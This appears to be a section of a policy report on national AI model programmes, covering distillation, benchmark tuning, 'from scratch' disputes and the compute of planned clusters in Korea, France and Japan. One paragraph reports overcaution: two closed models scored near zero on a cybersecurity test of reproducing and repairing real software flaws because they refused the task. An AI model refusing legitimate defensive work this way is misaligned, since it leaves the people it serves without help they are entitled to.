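### Text from stronger models

A stronger model can also write training text for a weaker one. It can produce worked solutions and clear explanations that are rare on the web, so the weaker model learns more from each token. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

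The training compute figure leaves out the compute other models used to generate the training data. Upstage used other open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens for its first Solar Open model. At two operations per active parameter per token, models with 5 to 37 billion active parameters would have needed 4.5 × 10²² to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate that data, or 3–24% of the compute used to train Solar Open.

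Training the models that generated the data also took compute. A model such as DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as Solar Open. Upstage got part of the benefit of a run like that without having to do it itself.

Motif had similar help, since about 70% of its pre-training text came from Nvidia's free collection, which contains a lot of machine-written text. The other Korean teams could use the same collection, so access to it can't explain Motif's lead over them. The choice of text and the post-training probably matter more. Motif may score higher because it trained seven specialist models and combined their skills in one, but nobody outside the company has tested how much this contributed.

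A model can also score higher by doing more computation when it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Large 4 a score of 26 at its high reasoning setting and 23 at medium. Both settings use the same weights, so the extra three points took no additional training. Raschka (2026) cautions that one can't tell from a difference in index scores whether architecture, data, post-training or reasoning settings caused it.

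### Are the models tuned to the tests?

Developers know which public tests count towards the index and can train on similar questions, which can raise a model's score more than its general ability. Artificial Analysis has responded by using more tests with private questions or answers. These tests' share of the index rose from 20% in August to 40% on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted to prevent gaming. The share rose to 45% in the next update and to 60% in version 5.

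These changes are a partial test for tuning, because a model tuned to the public tests should lose more of its score than others when private tests replace them. In September, Motif 3 lost 29% of its score, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model with a similar score, lost 27%. This small difference doesn't suggest that Motif tuned its model more than OpenAI did, although the two models may have lost points on different tests.

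The October change seems to have lowered open models' scores more. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 falls from 38 to 25 points* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, 12 models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Tuning could explain this pattern, but so could harder tests that separate strong models from average ones.

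GDP.pdf, one of the tests added in September, shows how this can happen. Models answer questions about long professional documents. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. Motif 3 passed 5% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 33%. If a model's mistakes are independent, it will pass about a third of the tasks if it meets 92% of the criteria but only 5% if it meets 79%, so a moderate difference in reliability produces a sixfold difference in the score.

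Motif did better on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects. Its rating was 992, on a scale where OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 at medium effort is set to 1,000. Motif can't have trained on the questions, so this is good evidence that its model has real ability.

SK Telecom's technical report on A.X K2 gives strong results on simulated customer-support conversations and weak ones on web research. τ³-Bench Banking, a customer-support test, made up 14% of the August index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and no test in the index was specifically about web research. The model's uneven results could therefore come from tuning for the tests in the index.

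It could also come from SK Telecom's business. A phone company answers millions of customer questions and has good reason to train a model for that work. Web research requires different skills, such as choosing searches and checking one page against another over many steps. If SK Telecom was mainly trying to raise its index score, it had little success, since A.X K2 came third of the four. Testing the model on new support conversations from another industry would help separate the two explanations.

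Mistral paid for a different kind of test, in which professional annotators rated code from five models without knowing which model had written it. Mistral reports that Large 4 averaged 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for Claude Opus 5 and about 3.6 for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Both Chinese models score higher than Large 4 on the index but lower here, so these ratings don't suggest that Mistral concentrated on benchmarks at the expense of usefulness, although Mistral chose the test and published the result.

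Large 4 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test that involves reproducing and repairing real software flaws, higher than any other model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task, so the result doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than they are, though a defender may well prefer the model that agrees to help.

The index can also understate the abilities of national models. It is mostly in English, and Artificial Analysis publishes multilingual results separately. Sarvam's work on Indian languages therefore adds almost nothing to its score, although that work was a main reason India supported the company.

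### Disputes over "from scratch"

The foreign parts that got Naver disqualified in South Korea were Alibaba's encoders, which turn images and sound into a form the language model can process. Kan and colleagues explain that the encoders are separate from the language model and that the rules did not originally make clear whether teams could use them. The government settled the question only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate Naver.

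Reusing an encoder is common. Lu and colleagues list SigLIP-2, a Google design, as the vision encoder in Alibaba's own Qwen3-VL. Naver's language model could work without the borrowed parts, although it couldn't process images or audio until Naver replaced them. The ministry's rule was reasonable, but setting it after the submissions was unfair to Naver.

Upstage faced a more serious accusation in January 2026, when the head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, said that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of almost the same size. The main evidence was that the weights in the two models' normalisation layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means two lists of numbers are exactly proportional.

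That sounds damning, but these weights are scaling factors that usually start at 1 and stay positive. If two unrelated lists have the same average and their entries typically differ from it by 10%, then:

cosine similarity ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²) = 0.99

Two separately trained models can therefore easily produce the same similarity score. Upstage responded by showing outside experts its training logs and saved versions of the model from different points in the run. The accuser later apologised. Training records are much stronger evidence than a similarity score, because a developer that started from someone else's finished model would have no record of the model's early, nearly random stages.

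Upstage borrowed design ideas from other models and used text they generated, as most developers do, but it trained its own weights and learned how to carry out a large training run. Sarvam-M and K2-Think depended on foreign developers more fundamentally, because Sarvam started with Mistral's weights and K2-Think's Emirati developers started with Alibaba's.

### When is adapting enough?

For many government uses, starting from foreign weights is enough. Lu and colleagues compare buying access to a model, adapting an open one and training from scratch. Adapting costs far less than training from scratch, and the government still controls the finished weights and where the model runs. This suits a ministry that mainly wants a model that is better at the local language or has to keep its data on its own servers.

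Singapore's state-funded SEA-LION team saved compute by adapting Llama 70B for Southeast Asian languages, using 200 billion tokens of further pre-training. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $210,000 at the October rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. Meta used 84 times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3 70B. The Singapore team also had to build its own tests, because there were no good ones for Lao or Khmer.

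Some needs take even less compute, because a government can leave a purchased model unchanged and have it look up answers in a private database. Singapore's skills agency analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way.

A government that adapts an existing model doesn't control what the original developer put into it. Most open developers publish weights but not all their training data, so a ministry can't fully check what the model learned or why it presents a historical dispute the way it does. Training from scratch gives the government that control, and Lu and colleagues think it matters most for sensitive state functions and for services that have to keep working in a crisis.

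Future supply is also a risk, as it is with Britain's Jupiter-N. Kan and colleagues point out that open licences are getting stricter. For example, Moonshot requires any company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3.

Training from scratch doesn't remove the need for updates either. Lu and colleagues note that commercial providers often replace their models within a year, and users may leave a government model that falls behind. If a ministry pays for one training run and then disbands the team, its model will become outdated, much as it would if the ministry relied on foreign developers and they stopped publishing.

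### Can any major state afford a near-leading model?

Kan and colleagues are right that any major state could afford a near-leading open model like Motif 3. The computing for Motif 3 cost $15 million, and a major state could afford ten times that. In August, Motif 3 was well ahead of the best American open models, Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines.

But money doesn't guarantee a high score, and another country could spend $15 million and end up with a model like Sarvam's. LG probably used about three times as much compute as Motif, counting what K-EXAONE 2.0 inherited from its predecessor, but scored 16 points lower. Sarvam used three-quarters as much as Motif and scored far lower still, although it released its model five months earlier.

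"Near-leading" also applies only to open models. In August, Motif 3 was six points behind the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 16 behind Claude Opus 5, the best closed model. Kan and colleagues say that a gap of ten points or more on this index has almost always meant a step change in capability, which would put Motif 3 more than one step behind Claude Opus 5.

The gap was wider on the November index, where Large 4 scored 26 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The tests had changed, so this does not mean that national models fell behind by that much in three months. The October update alone lowered the score of Large 4's preview from 66% of Claude Opus 5.5's to 43%, without any change to either model. South Korea's target of 95% of the leading models' performance therefore has little meaning unless the ministry also names the tests.

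Chinese developers have come closer to the best closed models. Le Fil IA reports that Artificial Analysis put the gap between the best closed and open models at 12 points on the new index. That figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Without it, the gap was 26 points. The weights were available by early December, when Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the model about three months behind the best closed ones.

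A government that only wants a high score can download Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B for free. It scored 52 in August, five points more than Motif 3, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). Qwen has 27 billion parameters and Motif 3 has 314 billion, so Qwen also needs much less memory to run. The better reason to spend $15 million is to have a team that can train the next model if Alibaba stops publishing its own.

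## Could the clusters now planned reach the frontier?

Mistral in France, the South Korean government and Noetra in Japan each own or plan a cluster that could carry out a training run of around 10²⁶ FLOP or more in three months. Such a run would be roughly 4 to 14 times the size of the largest national run so far. A run on the Japanese cluster could come close in size to that of Grok 4, which dates from July 2025. But if American runs keep growing at their past rate, each of these clusters will still be far below the frontier when it opens.

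### South Korea's frontier project

South Korea's science ministry plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier model from March 2027, ten times the budget of its existing competition. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that about 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, and 800 billion won is for training data. The state will take shares instead of giving grants, so the public gets part of any return, and the companies must match the state's money with private funds.

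The ministry lowered its ambitions within a month of announcing the project. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reports that in September officials spoke of a model on a par with the world's frontier models. In October the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it was unrealistic to aim for parity with America's richest companies. Lee's *Government to open 4.7 trillion won "Frontier AI" call in December* (2026) reports that Ryu thought Korea could instead get close to the leading Chinese open models if private investors matched the state's money. That is still ambitious, since the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best closed models in early December.

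The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. *Science ministry's 2027 budget fixed at 29.7 trillion won* (Park, 2026) gives 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to start work on the model. This is presumably the same money as in the ministry's September figures, which add up to 4.675 trillion won. *Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion won into AI next year* (Seo, 2026) lists those figures as 3.85 trillion for GPUs, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for talent.

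The Korean GPU budget comes to about $285,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral borrowed for each of its GB300s and the equipment around it. A Rubin GPU is faster than a GB300, and the Korean figure may include buildings, electricity and several years of operation. Even so, at Mistral's price the same money would buy about 47,000 GB300s, which could do three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as 10,000 Rubins. The budget per chip is also about twice what the state is paying in a separate purchase. That purchase is for 10,000 chips at 2 trillion won, some of them Vera Rubins, supplied through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice (Choi, 2026, *Government to supply 10,000 of the latest GPUs*).

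### Two programmes at once

The existing competition will continue alongside the new project. Its third stage runs until the end of January, and in mid-February the ministry will choose two winners from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Each winner will get about 1,000 GPUs for the rest of 2027.

The ministry first considered giving the frontier project to those two winners. It decided on a separate call for applicants because it expected accusations of favouritism with more than 10,000 GPUs at stake, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October (Seo, 2026, *Bae Kyung-hoon: Frontier AI was not a presidential order*). The ministry planned to open the call as soon as the budget passed and to choose companies as early as February. The competition's winners may get some priority but no automatic place, and companies outside the competition can apply, which might let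 Motif back in.

The overlap has drawn criticism. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), an expert who judged the competition says companies were bound to be confused by a new call that opened before the old evaluation had finished. The article also quotes two professors with broader doubts. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists, which would leave little reason to keep funding the others. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to define its goal and timetable, and to avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

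Bae answers that the two programmes serve different needs. The competition's models are for industry and public services, while the frontier model is for cybersecurity and scientific problems that current models can't solve. This division makes sense if the smaller models turn out to be much cheaper to run, but otherwise Lee Seong-yeob is probably right.

Private funding is also uncertain. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, described the project as 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money, and asked whether companies would be pressured to contribute. In a mid-October column, *Frontier AI gets 4.7 trillion won, but still no blueprint*, Yoo (2026) complained that companies could not tell what they would gain by joining. Later that month Bae said the ministry had not yet decided whether to set up a special-purpose company.

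After the budget passed, concern shifted to who would be left out. *Government to pour 9.4 trillion won into AI* (Kim, 2026) reports calls for the state to buy more Korean AI services and to set aside GPUs for small companies and universities. If those GPUs came from the frontier cluster, the main training run would have to be smaller.

### What the clusters could train

The hardware formula gives the largest run that each cluster could complete in 90 days at 35% utilisation. A Rubin GPU performs up to 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Nvidia specifications published by Wccftech, so for South Korea:

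10,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 4,000 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Cluster | Chips | Opens | 16-bit run (FLOP) | 8-bit run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 13,800 GB300s | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| South Korea's frontier project | 10,000 Rubins | March 2027 at the earliest | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Noetra (Japan) | 27,500 Rubins | June 2028 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
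| BharatGen (India) | 13,640, if all are H100s | – | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

In 16-bit arithmetic, none of these runs would match the training compute of Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Noetra's would be 1.7 times smaller, South Korea's 4.6 times and Mistral's 5.3 times.

The totals in the 8-bit column are much higher because Nvidia designed Rubin for low-precision arithmetic. Its 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, whereas on earlier chips the ratio was two. The 8-bit totals would let South Korea match Grok 4 and Noetra train a model more than twice as large, but chips that calculate faster also spend more of their time waiting for data. When SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with 8-bit arithmetic on B200s, it reached only about 10% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. At 10%, the totals would be 5.6 × 10²⁵ for Mistral, 1.4 × 10²⁶ for South Korea and 3.9 × 10²⁶ for Noetra.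 The 16-bit column is therefore the safer guide, at least until someone reports a large training run on Rubin.

BharatGen's row is based on promised chips, which may not all be H100s or in one place. In the Gulf, there is no public chip count for a cluster reserved for the next domestic model. The European Commission has proposed AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. If the chips were Blackwells, one site could train a model with 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than was used to train Grok 4. But the sites are meant to serve many companies and researchers, so any one developer can expect only a small share of the machine, as with Isambard-AI in Britain.

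### A moving target

By the time these clusters open, Grok 4 will be an old model. A fairer comparison starts from the inferred frontier of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, places it in mid-2026, and lets it grow fivefold a year:

| Cluster | Frontier when it opens (FLOP) | Times below, 16-bit | Times below, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 14 | 7 |
| South Korea | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 40 | 9 |
| Noetra | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 110 | 25 |

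Noetra has the largest cluster but also the largest gap to the frontier, because it opens last. Delay would be just as harmful to South Korea's project, which starts in March 2027 but may receive its GPUs later. Every six months of waiting would more than double South Korea's gap.

All three developers would still be closer to the frontier than they are now. A full training run in 16-bit arithmetic would shrink South Korea's gap from about 390 times to 40, Japan's from 570 to 110 and Mistral's from 76 to 14.

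The projection for 2028 is the least reliable figure here because it depends heavily on how fast American training runs grow. American companies can't keep making their runs longer, and each step up now costs billions. If growth slowed to threefold a year after March 2027, Noetra's cluster would still open about 57 times below the frontier in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Experiments, text and people

No developer can spend all its chip time on final runs. South Korea's 10,000 Rubins could perform 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic if they ran all year at 35% utilisation. OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax used between 10% and 23% of their research computing for final runs. The same shares would leave South Korea with 0.4 to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its final run, so the 90-day figure is close to a ceiling.

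Post-training takes chip time too, such as the three weeks of reinforcement learning for Mistral Large 4. Mistral also needs its cluster for customers.

The supply of text has not usually limited the size of national runs, but at this scale it could. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model with 300 billion active parameters, six times as many as Large 4, would need about 60 trillion tokens. SK Telecom had 16 trillion usable tokens for A.X K2. Seo reports that the 800 billion won for data should buy about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality text, or roughly 60 cents per thousand tokens. That text may help the model a lot in Korean, but it is less than 2% of what the run would need. The rest would have to come from the web, from repeating data or from text generated by other models. A model with many more active parameters would need fewer tokens for the same compute, but it would be expensive to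 run.

The 25 billion won budgeted for talent is about $18 million, less than 1% of what the ministry plans to spend on GPUs. The companies will presumably pay most of the salaries themselves, but South Korea's recent experience suggests that it is easier to buy chips than to find people ready to use them. According to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, only 51.8% of 10,104 GPUs that the state had allocated to 215 projects were in use as of September 2026. Most of them were B200s. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, the idle GPUs could have performed about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly nine times the compute used to train K-EXAONE 2.0. The chips were probably too scattered for a single training run, but the government could have arranged at least some of them differently.

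### Whose gigawatts?

The clusters above are tiny compared with the data centres that companies plan to build in the same countries. In July 2026, South Korea announced $919 billion of investment in data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts due by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Kan and colleagues report that, of the first 8.4 gigawatts, SK Group will build 5 gigawatts, the energy and retail conglomerate GS Group 2.4 gigawatts and Naver 1 gigawatt. Kan and colleagues have identified three active sites with a planned total of 4.4 gigawatts.

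They estimate that Motif's 768 B200s draw under 2 megawatts, or at most 2.6 kilowatts a chip. If a Rubin GPU and its share of the equipment need about 3 kilowatts, the frontier project's 10,000 chips will draw about 30 megawatts, less than 0.4% of the first phase's 8.4 gigawatts. Much of the remaining capacity may go to American tenants, but Kan and colleagues point out that having it in the country gives South Korea the option of a far larger effort later. A tenth of the first phase could support a 90-day run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on Rubin GPUs. A Korean developer would have to outbid American tenants for that capacity or persuade the government to reserve it before those tenants sign.

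Naver is the most interesting builder because it also trains models. It has signed up for 200 megawatts of Nvidia systems. At 3 kilowatts a chip, that would be about 65,000 Rubins, over six times as many as the state is buying for the frontier project. *Naver signs $9 billion AI infrastructure deal with Brookfield* (Byun, 2026) reports that the investment firm Brookfield will create a company to invest up to $9 billion in GPUs and data centres. The deal also met the last condition for Nvidia to buy a $1 billion stake in Naver. Naver, which the ministry disqualified in January, could therefore end up with more chips than the developers the ministry chose. But it will have to earn back the cost, and renting the chips to customers is a surer way to do that than training a model.

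The Gulf has a similar division. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned for 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI as the anchor tenant of the first gigawatt. MBZUAI, however, trained K2-V2 on 3,200 chips. In India, Google is building a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam. Neither site adds much to what local developers can train unless those developers can rent part of it.

Mistral at least controls its own sites. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out plans for up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, about half the power that OpenAI's whole fleet used at the end of 2025. To pay for it, Mistral is asking large companies to commit to buying capacity for several years, in what it calls European Compute Units. Customers can use that capacity for any of Mistral's computing products, and its platform will also host other developers' open models, starting with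 Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The commitments make a large cluster easier to finance, but they also reserve much of it for customers. Mistral has not said what share it will keep for training.

### Would a joint run help?

Ryu told reporters that the companies in South Korea's competition had said they would need to pool resources, instead of dividing the GPUs among rivals, to compete at the frontier. The same argument could apply between countries. In 16-bit arithmetic, the French, South Korean and Japanese clusters could together perform 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the same number used to train Grok 4.

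The partners couldn't easily spread one training run across their clusters, since even the links between servers in one building were slow enough to hold SK Telecom back. They would do better to pay for a single cluster, though most of them would then be spending public money on chips in another country. Each could keep a copy of the finished weights, but the host would control the cluster, and the partners would have to agree on how much of the training text should be in each language.

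EuroLLM shows that universities and companies from several countries can train a model together, but it used only about 1/200 of the compute that South Korea's new cluster could deliver in 90 days. Nobody had to give up a national project to take part at that scale, whereas a joint frontier run would require France, South Korea and Japan each to give up the cluster they are counting on for their own model.
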